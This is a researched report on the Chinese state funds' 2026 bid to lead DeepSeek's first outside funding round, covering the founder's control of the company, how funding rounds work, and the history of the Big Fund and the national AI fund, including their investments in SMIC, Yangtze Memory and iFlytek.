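# The Chinese state funds' bid to lead DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026

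## DeepSeek and its decision to take outside money

On 6 May 2026 two news organisations reported that a Chinese state fund was in talks to lead the first outside investment in DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that trains large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The two reports named different funds. The Financial Times, in *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*, named the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, through which the central state buys stakes in chip companies. Reuters, in *DeepSeek could be valued at up to $50 billion in first fundraising* (2026), named the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), a 60-billion-yuan fund whose main backer is the Big Fund.

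Neither fund led the round. When it closed in June, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The national AI fund invested about 1 billion yuan (around $150 million), according to the Chinese technology publication Guiji Guancha Pro (2026).

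On 19 May, about four weeks before the round closed, Fortune (2026) reported the state funds' bid as a completed deal. It wrote that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment and that "The check came from the Chinese government."

### The company and the hedge fund behind it

Liang set up DeepSeek in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a computer-driven hedge fund he had co-founded in the mid-2010s. Most people outside China first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, an open model that it said it had trained with a fraction of the computing power its American rivals used.

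High-Flyer supplied chips as well as cash, and it had bought them early. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili, 于丽丽, 2023), an interview with Liang, describes two clusters of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. The first cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 processors. The second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By one Chinese count, no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 processors at the time. High-Flyer was managing more than 100 billion yuan by 2021, and Liang said its research budget would pay for DeepSeek's work.

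Later accounts differ on whether the money was High-Flyer's or Liang's own. In practice there was little difference, because he controlled both firms.

On paper, High-Flyer was not a shareholder in DeepSeek. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile compiled from Chinese company records, lists Liang as owning 1% in January 2025 and the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en as owning 99%. Liang held 50.1% of that partnership directly and more through a second partnership. GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026) put his combined direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at 84.29%. TechCrunch found in similar records that the rest belonged to people affiliated with him.

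In late April 2026, with reports of a funding round already circulating, Liang raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1% to 34%. The company's registered capital (the sum its shareholders have formally committed to it) rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* that all of the increase came from Liang. The partnership's stake fell from 99% to 66%, although it had sold nothing. Liu still gave Liang's overall ownership as 84.3%, but that looks like the old total. If Liang's share of the partnership stayed at about 84.1%, his total would be 34% plus 84.1% of 66%, or 89.5%, which is the figure the Financial Times took from company filings in May.

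Liang's direct 34% stake probably matters more than the five points added to the 84% he already had. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, including changes to the charter, new capital, mergers and dissolution, so anyone with more than a third of the votes can block them. The direct stake gave Liang that veto in his own name, whatever later happened to the partnership's 66%. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* cited market observers who saw the move as a standard precaution before institutional investors arrive.

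### Why Liang had turned investors away

In the 2023 interview, some of the reluctance came from investors. Liang said he was talking to possible funders and had found that venture capitalists wanted an exit (a sale or stock-market listing that turns their shares into cash) and products as soon as possible. A laboratory that put research first would have trouble raising money from them.

A year later he was no longer looking for funding. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview, he said that DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans and that money had never been its problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. He added that more investment did not mean more innovation, or the big firms would already have monopolised it.

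After DeepSeek released R1, investors including Tencent and Alibaba approached its founder. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that he was still in no hurry to take outside money. He did not want investors who would interfere with his control and the company's decisions, according to Quartz's *DeepSeek's founder isn't interested in investors for now*, which summarised the report. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* described him as hesitant to take money that could change DeepSeek's practice of giving its models away.

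DeepSeek's founder was also cautious about government-linked investors because a connection to Beijing could make it harder for the company's models to win users abroad, according to *INVESTORS WANT A PIECE OF DEEPSEEK ITS FOUNDER SAYS NOT NOW*, an excerpt of the Journal's report in Magzter. The state-owned Bank of China had already proposed a low-interest loan. A loan carries no shares or votes, so it would have raised less concern about control than an equity stake.

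### What changed in the spring of 2026

On 17 April, The Information (2026) was the first to report that DeepSeek had changed course and was in talks to raise outside capital, at a valuation above $10 billion. Five people familiar with the matter said the company wanted more money for the costly race to build leading models.

Within days, the Financial Times gave a different explanation in *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*. Its sources said that DeepSeek needed a price for its shares but had no urgent need for capital, and that it expected to raise only a nominal sum, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

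DeepSeek's problem was pay, because AI researchers receive much of their income as stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. An option is worth something only if the shares rise above that price and the holder can eventually sell them. DeepSeek's only valuation was its own. An industry insider quoted in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) argued that the best researchers will discount such paper wealth until outside institutions confirm a price by investing. By contrast, investors had valued DeepSeek's rival Moonshot at $18 billion in its latest round, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had publicly traded shares in Hong Kong.

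Some researchers had already left. Guo Daya, a leading author of the R1 paper, went to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for a package reportedly worth close to 100 million yuan a year, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. Wang Bingxuan left for Tencent, and Luo Fuli, who had worked on the architecture of an earlier model, joined Xiaomi. It is less clear how serious these losses were, because the Financial Times also heard that only a few people had left and that most of the staff were devoted to Liang's way of working.

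Liang's fallback plans make the pay explanation more believable. If the fundraising failed, he was considering a share buyback or a formula that would value the company on its performance. Either would have given the options a price without bringing in any money, and a buyback would have used some up.

By May, with the valuation rising, Liang might raise more than planned to pay for computing capacity, one person considering an investment told the Financial Times. Reuters reported a target of $3 billion to $4 billion for computing and employee benefits. After the round closed, The Information reported, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, that he had changed his mind because of Anthropic's April release of a preview of Mythos, a model that the American company described as able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's retelling, *DeepSeek’s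 $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026), Liang concluded that matching models of that class would take far more data and computing.

These accounts are more compatible than they first seem. Raising a few hundred million dollars is enough to set a price for employees' options but does little to help a developer keep up with Anthropic, and pricing options doesn't require $7 billion. The small April round therefore looks like a pay measure, and the large June round looks like a way to buy computing power. It is less clear when buying computing power became a goal, since The Information's sources were already talking about a war chest on 17 April. Perhaps DeepSeek had both motives from the start, and different people in the talks stressed different ones.

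Liang's reported remarks only partly explain the decision. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated parts of what purports to be a record of his meeting with investors in May, but he has not confirmed that the record is genuine. In one answer he says that DeepSeek cannot afford as much high-quality labelled data as American developers buy. In another he says that the bottleneck for such data is time and has little to do with capital. He spoke more plainly about money when asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, answering that DeepSeek had to survive as a company and that "the government won't give me a single cent".

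His remark is odd, coming in the same month as the reports about the two state funds. It makes sense if he meant subsidies rather than share purchases, for which a state fund expects something in return.

### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a private company sells shares, usually new ones, to a group of investors at one negotiated price. For example, a company might have 900 shares, of which the founder holds 810 (90%) and colleagues hold 90. If the founder and the investors agree that the company is worth 900 million yuan before the investment, which is called its pre-money valuation, each share is worth 1 million yuan. The company then sells 100 new shares for 100 million yuan. It now has 1,000 shares and an extra 100 million yuan in cash, so its post-money valuation is 1 billion yuan and the investors own 10% of it.

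The founder still has 810 shares, but they now make up only 81% of the company, an effect called dilution. A founder with enough cash can reduce it by buying some of the new shares. Buying 50 of the 100 new shares would leave the founder with 86%.

If the investors had negotiated the pre-money valuation down to 400 million yuan, the same 100 million would have bought them a fifth of the company. DeepSeek's reported plan in April was to raise $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, which would have meant selling only about 3% of the company. The June round was much larger, but so was the valuation. By Jiang's figures, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of about 400 billion, so the buyers, who included Liang himself, received roughly an eighth of the company.

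Shares normally carry votes, but a founder can raise money without giving investors votes by having them invest through a limited partnership. The general partner makes the partnership's decisions, while the limited partners supply money and don't help run it. In the example, suppose the outside investors pay their 50 million yuan into a partnership with the founder as general partner, and the partnership buys the other 50 shares. The outsiders then have a claim on 5% of the company's value but no say in how it is run. The founder owns 86% of the company and controls 91% of the votes. Most of DeepSeek's outside investors accepted this kind of arrangement in June, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

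### What leading the round would have meant

The lead investor normally settles all this with the founder. It examines the company's books, negotiates the price and usually puts in the largest outside sum. It also negotiates board seats, vetoes over particular decisions, what the company must disclose, and any lock-up, a period in which investors may not sell. The other investors mostly either accept the resulting terms or don't invest.

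A state fund that leads a round helps set the price every investor pays and what they can demand of the company afterwards. A state fund that only takes part can decline or try to negotiate an exception for itself. The national AI fund seems to have negotiated one, since it invested in DeepSeek directly while most of the others went through Liang's partnership. Such an exception can be valuable, but it doesn't change the price or the other investors' terms.

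A lead investor's advantage depends on how badly the founder needs the money. Liang had other interested investors and held almost 90% of the shares. In April he was unwilling to show potential investors more than the bare minimum of financial figures. A state fund leading the round would have been guaranteed a part in the negotiations but might not have got the terms it wanted.

Liang still had reasons to want a state fund. A person familiar with the April talks told the Financial Times that the best partners would be companies with strong cloud and computing capacity, and that failing those, "state-backed funds with no performance pressure may be the most suited investors". Such a fund would be less likely to press for the quick exit that had put him off venture capital in 2023. But his worry from 2025 was a reason not to let one lead the round, because foreign customers wary of Beijing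 would have found a lead investor harder to overlook than a fund with a small stake.

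## The Big Fund from 2014 to 2024

The Big Fund had been investing in chip companies for more than eleven years, usually as a minority shareholder, when it was linked to the DeepSeek talks.

The government created the fund because China was importing so many chips. In 2013 the country spent $232.2 billion on imported chips, more than on imported oil, China Daily (2014) reported. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national guideline for the industry in June 2014. The guideline provided for a leading group of senior officials and a special investment fund, according to Xinhua's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014). It also set targets for chip companies' combined sales to reach 350 billion yuan by 2015 and grow by about 20% a year until 2020, and for the main parts of the industry to match the world's best by 2030.

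The fund began that September as a company with shareholders. Its founders included the investment arm of China Development Bank (a state bank that finances government priorities), the state tobacco monopoly, the phone company China Mobile and a Beijing city investment company, according to Xinhua's *China sets up investment fund for integrated circuit industry* (2014). The finance ministry held the largest stake, a little over a third.

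China has many such government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies in favoured industries, often by buying shares. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their total commitments over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan. The Big Fund's three phases total about 687 billion yuan, less than a tenth of that. Provinces also set up their own chip funds, worth tens of billions of dollars by 2016, according to King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016).

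### How the fund invests

The shareholders supply the money, but a separate firm, Sino IC Capital, invests it and manages the investments. The fund's board sets the strategy and approves the largest projects. China Development Bank owns 45% of Sino IC Capital, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into Big Fund III to Boost Chip Development* (2024).

Official policy limits which companies the fund can choose. The 2014 announcement put chip manufacturing first, followed by design, equipment and materials. The fund mostly backed companies that already led one of these fields in China. According to the South China Morning Post, more than 67% of its funding went to foundries, which are factories that make chips designed by other companies.

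The first phase invested in 75 projects at 23 companies, according to an analysis that TrendForce cited. The companies included foundries, the chip packager JCET, the equipment maker NAURA and the chip-design software developer Empyrean. Sayari, a firm that traces corporate ownership, counts more than 3,000 companies, some of them in real estate. Most of the difference is probably indirect holdings, because the fund also invests in smaller funds and its companies own stakes in other companies.

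The fund sometimes buys new shares in a listed company. In other cases it pays for part of a single factory, which the parent company runs. Its stakes can be large without giving it control. In 2023, for example, it paid 14.56 billion yuan for 33.15% of Changxin Xinqiao, a memory-chip company.

To get its money back, the fund usually needs its companies to list on a stock exchange, where it can sell its shares gradually. By March 2023 it was reducing its stakes in several listed chip companies. It can also exchange a stake in an unlisted factory for shares in the listed parent, as it did with SMIC in 2026.

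### Three phases

The fund has raised money three times, each time through a new company with its own shareholders. The sizes below come from CITIC Securities, a Chinese brokerage.

| Phase | Set up | Capital | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip factories, with some design, packaging and equipment |
| Big Fund II | October 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan | The wider supply chain, alongside factories |
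| Big Fund III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Equipment and materials |

The fund's stated emphasis moved towards suppliers as American restrictions made foreign equipment harder to buy. However, the brokerage CSC Financial estimated that 75% of the second phase's money still went into chip factories, which need far more money than most suppliers.

Big Fund III is about as large as the first two phases combined, and all 19 of its shareholders belong to the state, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025). TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists stakes of 17.44% for the finance ministry and 10.47% for an arm of the China Development Bank, which come to 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. Six large state-owned commercial banks promised 114 billion yuan, about a third of the fund,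 according to China Daily (2024). CITIC Securities put the share of local state companies from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong province at 27.62%, or 95 billion yuan. The other state investors account for the remaining 39 billion yuan or so.

The commercial banks were a notable addition because they have their own depositors and shareholders and would not normally buy stakes in young equipment makers. They also had years to pay; China Construction Bank, for example, promised 21.5 billion yuan within ten years of the fund's registration, Caixin reported. More than a year after the launch, the fund had secured only part of its 344 billion yuan because Beijing had become more careful about chip investments, according to *China’s $50 Billion Chip Fund Switches Tack to Fight US Curbs*, a 2025 news report based on unnamed sources. The sources expected the shortfall to be temporary, but the usual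 $47.5 billion figure for Big Fund III still overstates the cash available in its first years.

### SMIC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker. In February 2015 the Big Fund agreed to buy 4.7 billion new SMIC shares at HK$0.6593 each, for about HK$3.1 billion ($400 million). The new shares equalled 13.1% of SMIC's existing shares, according to Electronics360's *China Pumps Cash Into SMIC* (2015), or about 11.6% of the enlarged total. Datang and Country Hill, two existing shareholders owned by the Chinese state, also had the right to buy new shares, SMIC (2015) announced, and the fund's percentage would fall slightly if they did.

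SMIC could spend the money on equipment, factories, debt repayment and general corporate purposes. In return, the fund received the right to nominate one director, according to SMIC (2015). The fund could question management through that director, and it could decide whether to invest again. With one director and less than an eighth of the votes, it could not choose SMIC's chief executive or set the company's production plans. It could probably have achieved more by acting with the other state shareholders, but that power would have come from the state's combined holdings.

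Later investments went largely into SMIC's factories. In January 2018 SMIC, the Big Fund and a Shanghai city fund agreed to raise the capital of one Shanghai subsidiary from $210 million to $3.5 billion, according to a SMIC circular to shareholders. SMIC intended the subsidiary's plant to make its most advanced chips. In 2020 the Big Fund's second phase and other state funds added about $2.2 billion, and the subsidiary's capital rose to $6.5 billion. Because the funds invested in the subsidiary, SMIC could build the factory without borrowing the full cost or selling as many of its own shares.

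The fund's stake in another SMIC factory company, in Beijing, shows how it can exit an investment. The fund and four other investors owned 49% of the company, and SMIC owned the rest. In June 2026 SMIC bought out all five with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). That price valued the whole company at about 83 billion yuan. The Big Fund exchanged a stake that few outsiders would have bought for publicly traded shares and became SMIC's third-largest shareholder.

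### Yangtze Memory and the collapse of Tsinghua Unigroup

The fund had less influence over who controlled Yangtze Memory Technologies, which makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and computers. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group 51% owned by Tsinghua University, formed the company in July 2016 by combining its memory business with XMC, a state-owned chipmaker in Wuhan. XMC already had state backing for a $24 billion memory-chip complex. The new company had registered capital of 18.9 billion yuan, and the Big Fund was one of its shareholders, according to *Tsinghua Leads Creation of $2.8 Billion Chinese Chip Giant* (2016).

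Unigroup, another state-backed group, would run the national memory-chip champion that the Big Fund had helped to start. USITO's *Tsinghua Unigroup acquires XMC* reported that Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, agreed to take a management role in partnership with the fund and the Hubei provincial government. That December, according to Caixin's *Unigroup Pays 19.7 Billion Yuan for Control of Hubei Chipmaker* (2016), Unigroup announced that one of its listed units would pay 19.7 billion yuan for a controlling stake.

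That arrangement became a problem when Unigroup, which had tried to build a large chip business through acquisitions, ran out of money. It defaulted on its bonds in late 2020 and was in bankruptcy restructuring by July 2021. Yangtze Memory tried to distance itself from Unigroup, presumably to reassure suppliers and lenders. YMTC's *Statement* (2021) called Unigroup "one of the financial investors" and said that Yangtze Memory was run by its own managers and had plenty of capital. DigiTimes says Yangtze Memory started as a Unigroup subsidiary, which fits the 2016 plans better. The 2022 restructuring took Yangtze Memory out of the group, and a Hubei state company now holds it through a parent company.

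The Big Fund's second phase then put 12.887 billion yuan into Yangtze Memory on 31 January 2023, according to company records cited by Gao. The timing was poor by ordinary investment standards, because a month earlier the United States had added the company to its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to listed companies without a licence. Yangtze Memory made a net profit of 531 million yuan in 2022 but lost 84.2 million yuan in the first nine months of 2023, according to Caixin's *Yangtze Memory’s Parent Restructures to Pave Way for IPO Amid Sanctions Pressures* (2025).

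The investment seems to have risen in value so far. In April 2025 new investors valued Yangtze Memory's parent at 161.6 billion yuan after their investment, when its registered capital was about 111.8 billion, according to zhangxinyue (2025). If the fund had paid one yuan for each yuan of registered capital and kept its whole stake, its 12.9 billion yuan would have been worth about 18.6 billion, a paper gain of about 45% in a little over two years.

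A stock-market listing would let the fund turn some of that gain into cash. In August 2026 Yangtze Memory completed the supervised preparation that Chinese companies go through before applying to list, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

The fund could decide whether Yangtze Memory got this money when other investors might have stayed away, but it could not protect the company from American export controls. The fund's shareholding also had not prevented Unigroup's debts from becoming a risk to the company.

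### The corruption investigations of 2022

Over about a month in the summer of 2022, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency confirmed that it was investigating at least six current and former executives of the fund and Sino IC Capital, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022). They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had headed Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020. Ren Kai, a vice-president of Sino IC Capital, came under investigation in September.

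The authorities released few details. The South China Morning Post suggested that the scandal could prove as big as the Hanxin affair of 2006, in which China's first home-grown computer chip turned out to be a fake. The accusations this time concerned people who allocated money and did not involve a fake product.

In January 2023 the party expelled Lu on suspicion of taking bribes, embezzling public funds and abusing his position. Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China’s Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023) reported that investigators had passed his case to prosecutors, who would decide whether to charge him. The authorities had not yet disclosed the results of the investigations into Ding, Ren or Wang Wenzhong, a partner at one of the smaller funds the Big Fund had invested in.

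The investigations also slowed the fund, which made few investments for several months before resuming in early 2023. Zhang Xin became its new head that March. The Yangtze Memory purchase was therefore among the first large deals after the pause. The published accusations don't show how much money the fund lost, or whether bribery led it to back bad companies. But they reveal a weakness in the fund's structure, because one small management firm controlled access to well over 100 billion yuan and the same person had run that firm for six years.

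The government kept the fund, and within two years of the first investigations it created a third phase larger than either of the previous two.

### Criticism and defence

Critics of the fund complain either that it wastes money or that it works well enough to hurt foreign competitors.

Unigroup is the best example of waste. It received more government support than any other chip company examined in an OECD study, according to TechNode (2019). Chinese progress was also uneven in the fund's early years. Under the 2014 policy, Chinese factories were meant to supply half of the country's chips by 2020, according to King & Spalding. Yet in 2018 the only Chinese chip company among the world's top 20 by revenue was HiSilicon, owned by the privately held Huawei.

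The OECD study *Measuring distortions in international markets* is more often used to argue that the fund distorts competition. It covered 21 large companies around the world and found that governments had given them more than $50 billion in support from 2014 to 2018. All 21 had benefited from research support and investment incentives. TechNode reported that Chinese companies received 86% of the below-market equity, in which the state buys shares and accepts a lower return than a private investor would demand, and that SMIC's total support exceeded 40% of its revenue. A chart by Sauvage and Steidl (2022) of the OECD shows that indirect ownership is one reason this support is hard to see from outside. The ownership links run from the finance ministry through the Big Fund and other state companies to SMIC, SMIC's Beijing factory and Unigroup.

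State support in China still appears unusually large. The OECD estimated in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers' subsidies exceeded 8% of their sales, according to BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute. This average covers grants and tax breaks as well as finance, and it can't be compared directly with SMIC's earlier 40%. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that support has risen in most regions since at least 2020, although companies in China still get more relative to their revenue.

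The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American chip industry, told the US government that the fund and other Chinese subsidies distort world markets and risk creating overcapacity, especially in older kinds of chips (SIA, 2025). It also said that guidance funds keep companies going without evidence that they are profitable or viable. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found China's chip policies, including guidance funds, unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. It imposed an additional tariff on Chinese chips, starting at 0% and due to rise in June 2027 (USTR, *Notice of Action*, 2025).

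SIA's members have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the companies the fund supports. Still, Unigroup lends some support to their complaint about unviable companies. The complaint fits Yangtze Memory less well, since by 2022 it was one of the few companies in the world mass-producing flash memory with 232 layers of storage cells. China Daily cited a Counterpoint Research estimate that it had 14% of the market. SMIC's production of 7-nanometre chips despite American restrictions was another achievement in what *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) described as the fund's mixed record.

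It is hard to know how much of this progress to credit to the fund. A Chinese study, *国家产业投资基金与企业创新* (*National industrial investment funds and corporate innovation*), tried to measure its effect using data on listed companies from 2009 to 2019. It compared how innovation changed after 2014 in companies that were exposed to the policy and companies that weren't. Innovation spending rose significantly more in the exposed group, and there was also a clear effect on innovation output. Most of the effect was in large companies, in industries that rely heavily on capital and technology, and in cities with many skilled workers. The study's explanation is that institutional shareholders can give managers stronger incentives to invest in innovation.

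This is useful evidence that the money did more than replace spending companies already planned. But the same 2014 policy brought chip companies other help, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the fund's shareholdings. The data also end before Unigroup's default and are little help in judging whether the gains were worth the cost.

In June 2026, Zhu He and Guo Kai, researchers at the Beijing think tank CF40, offered another defence. They examined more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and argued that the country's newer industries grow mainly through profits, internal cash and equity finance, with cheap credit playing a smaller part, according to Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. This answers complaints about cheap bank loans better than it answers complaints about the Big Fund, because the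 fund supplies equity.

The fund's defenders have a stronger argument when they point to its returns, since the state can earn back money it spends on shares, unlike money it gives as grants. SMIC merged every ten of its shares into one in 2016, so the price the fund paid in 2015 is equivalent to about HK$6.6 per share today. Shares SMIC issued in June 2026 were worth about 74 yuan each. Those are Shanghai shares, which usually cost more than SMIC's Hong Kong shares, but that explains only part of the large difference. Successful stakes like this one don't show the return on the whole portfolio, which also includes Unigroup.

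The fund was probably more useful for providing long-term funding to companies that already had factories and engineers than for judging corporate groups. China still depended on foreign suppliers for some of the hardest technology. In 2025 Big Fund III was giving priority to lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and to chip-design software, according to the news report on its change of strategy. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, and the American companies Cadence and Synopsys lead in chip-design software. The fund also planned to hold its investments for longer than the earlier phases had.

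### The mandate in 2024

Big Fund III had few legal limits on what it could invest in. According to TechNode, its registered business covered equity investment and the management of private equity and venture capital funds, which could include almost any industry. In January 2025 it used this freedom to finance the national AI fund.

The Big Fund's policy mandate covered what Chinese factories needed to make chips, including AI chips, but not the companies that trained models on them. Its third phase raised money in 2024 to invest in semiconductor equipment and materials, the Financial Times reported, and by May 2026 the fund had not publicly backed any of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals.

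## The national AI fund and earlier state stakes in model developers, January 2025 to April 2026

The national AI fund allowed the Big Fund's money to be invested in companies that train models. The AI fund began on 17 January 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures. A few days earlier, the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports and blacklisted more than two dozen Chinese companies, including the model developer Zhipu. The American measures probably didn't prompt the fund, because a fund of this size takes longer than a few days to arrange. DeepSeek's success didn't either, because news of the fund appeared on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1.

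### Who owns the fund and who runs it

The fund is a limited partnership with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025), citing company records, lists Big Fund III and a management company in Shanghai as partners. Big Fund III is the only limited partner and accounts for 60 billion yuan, zhangxinyue reported. The management company accounts for the remaining 60 million yuan, or 0.1%.

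Big Fund III's commitment of 60 billion was more than a sixth of its registered capital, and as much as the finance ministry had originally promised to Big Fund III itself. It's less clear how much of the money had been paid. According to zhangxinyue, Big Fund III injected the full amount, but more than a year after its launch it had collected only part of its own capital. The 60 billion is more likely a promise to pay over several years.

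Guozhi Investment (Shanghai) manages the national AI fund. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, described the company as state-backed in a republished South China Morning Post report. Big Fund III, a limited partner, supplies almost all the money the national AI fund invests, but formally it does not make the investments. Neither does Sino IC Capital, which invested the Big Fund's earlier money.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance guide the fund, according to Zhang Jianhua, an industry ministry official who presented it at a conference in Shenzhen in the spring of 2025. Guidance could mean anything from setting broad priorities to approving individual deals. The finance ministry is also connected to the fund as the largest shareholder in Big Fund III.

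In April 2026 the fund paid 850 million yuan for 0.80% of iFlytek, a listed company that makes speech and language software. About 849 million yuan of that came from Big Fund III. The finance ministry holds 17.44% of Big Fund III, so its proportional share of the purchase was about 148 million yuan, or 0.14% of iFlytek.

These fractions show whose money is at risk, but they are a poor guide to influence. The finance ministry could hardly affect iFlytek through a 0.14% stake. If the ministry influences what the national AI fund buys, it probably does so by guiding the fund directly.

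### Whether DeepSeek fitted the mandate

In Shenzhen, Zhang said the fund would invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. He emphasized embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act in the physical world, often as robots, and called it an effective route to commercial use. The fund has a 13-year life. Its stated approach is to "invest early, invest small" and to back work at the technical frontier. ChinaTalk contrasts the national AI fund's explicit focus on young companies with the Big Fund's approach.

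DeepSeek was clearly in the fund's field. The fund's long life also suited DeepSeek, since Liang had complained that venture capitalists wanted to cash out quickly. An investment in May 2026 could arguably have counted as early, because DeepSeek was less than three years old and had never sold shares to an outsider.

The investment looks large relative to the fund's capital. DeepSeek's $50 billion valuation, roughly 340 billion yuan, was more than five times that capital. If the fund had supplied half of a $4 billion round, the top of the range Reuters reported, it would have spent about 13.5 billion yuan, more than a fifth of its capital, on one company that other investors were already keen to finance.

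However, "early and small" seems to have been a preference, not a legal limit. Global Times reported that the fund's registered business scope covers private equity investment, investment management and asset management. Those terms don't restrict the size or age of the companies it can invest in. The fund had also set the preference aside before, when it bought shares in the publicly traded company iFlytek at a price that valued it at about 106 billion yuan.

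### The iFlytek purchase

iFlytek counts as a language-model developer, although it does other things as well. In February 2026 it released Spark X2, a large model that it had trained entirely on Chinese computing hardware, as ET Net (經濟通), in *科大訊飛發布星火X2大模型* (2026), reported. The company said that the model matched the best in the world at mathematics, reasoning and language understanding. Its choice of hardware probably appealed to a fund that gets its money from a chip investor.

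iFlytek set out to raise 4 billion yuan, mostly for computing. It planned to spend 2.4 billion on a computing platform, 800 million on a Spark model for education and related products, and the rest on working capital, according to its June 2026 announcement on the use of the money.

iFlytek raised 4 billion yuan by auctioning shares, according to a compliance report by its two underwriters (Guoyuan Securities and CSC Financial, 2026). The underwriters invited 237 investors, and 24 submitted bids on the morning of 10 April. Each bidder could name up to three prices and say how much it would spend at each. The underwriters worked down from the highest price until the bids, together with a fixed order from a company that iFlytek's chairman controls, covered the full amount. They reached that total at 44.33 yuan a share, and every buyer paid that price, including those that had offered more.

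The national AI fund offered 750 million yuan at 47.04 yuan a share, 850 million at 45.82 and 900 million at 42.86. The third price was too low, so the fund received 19,174,374 shares for 850 million yuan, the largest of the 14 allocations and a little over a fifth of the total. The next largest, at 700 million yuan, went to the second phase of another national fund, which invests in technology with both military and civilian uses. Funds belonging to the city of Hefei, where iFlytek has its headquarters, and to the surrounding province of Anhui each took 150 million.

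The shares cost about 10% less than their average market price over the previous 20 trading days. In exchange, the buyers agreed not to sell them for six months, or 18 months in the case of the chairman's company. The shares began trading on 24 April. At the end of June the fund was iFlytek's ninth-largest shareholder, and iFlytek (科大讯飞, 2026) classed it as state-owned.

The fund had a say in the price only as one of 24 bidders, and the lock-up was a condition of the sale. It could decide little beyond how much to bid. It therefore gained no practice in negotiating with a founder over price, votes and information, as a lead investor in DeepSeek, a private company, would have had to do.

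### The rest of the early portfolio

The national AI fund doesn't publish a list of what it owns. In October 2026 an industry ministry official, Wei Wei, told a press conference that it had invested in a number of good projects, but named none. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a comparison of three national funds by Sina (新浪网), lists about 16 investments pieced together from company records and press reports.

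Besides iFlytek and DeepSeek, the fund's holdings include 8.95% of the security company Chaitin and stakes in two robot makers, Deep Robotics (3.81%) and Galbot. Sina gives no purchase dates for Chaitin or Deep Robotics, so the fund may have bought either stake after the DeepSeek deal. Fundable, a data company, lists the fund as the lead investor in Deep Robotics, also without a date. If it invested in Deep Robotics before DeepSeek, it already had some experience leading a private round, though for a much smaller company.

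Sina found about 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed spending by the fund over 21 months, less than a tenth of its capital. Nearly 1 billion of that went to DeepSeek, so disclosed spending before that investment was at most about 4.4 billion yuan, or 7% of the fund's capital. Some deals have no published price, and the true figure may be much higher. Still, the fund had probably committed little of its money by May 2026 and could have afforded a large investment in DeepSeek, regardless of what its mandate said about small ones.

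### State investors in other model developers

iFlytek's largest shareholder belonged to the state long before the national AI fund arrived. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, held 10.01% at the end of 2023, according to a company disclosure in China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2024). The April 2026 share sale diluted this to 9.65%, which was still twelve times the national AI fund's stake.

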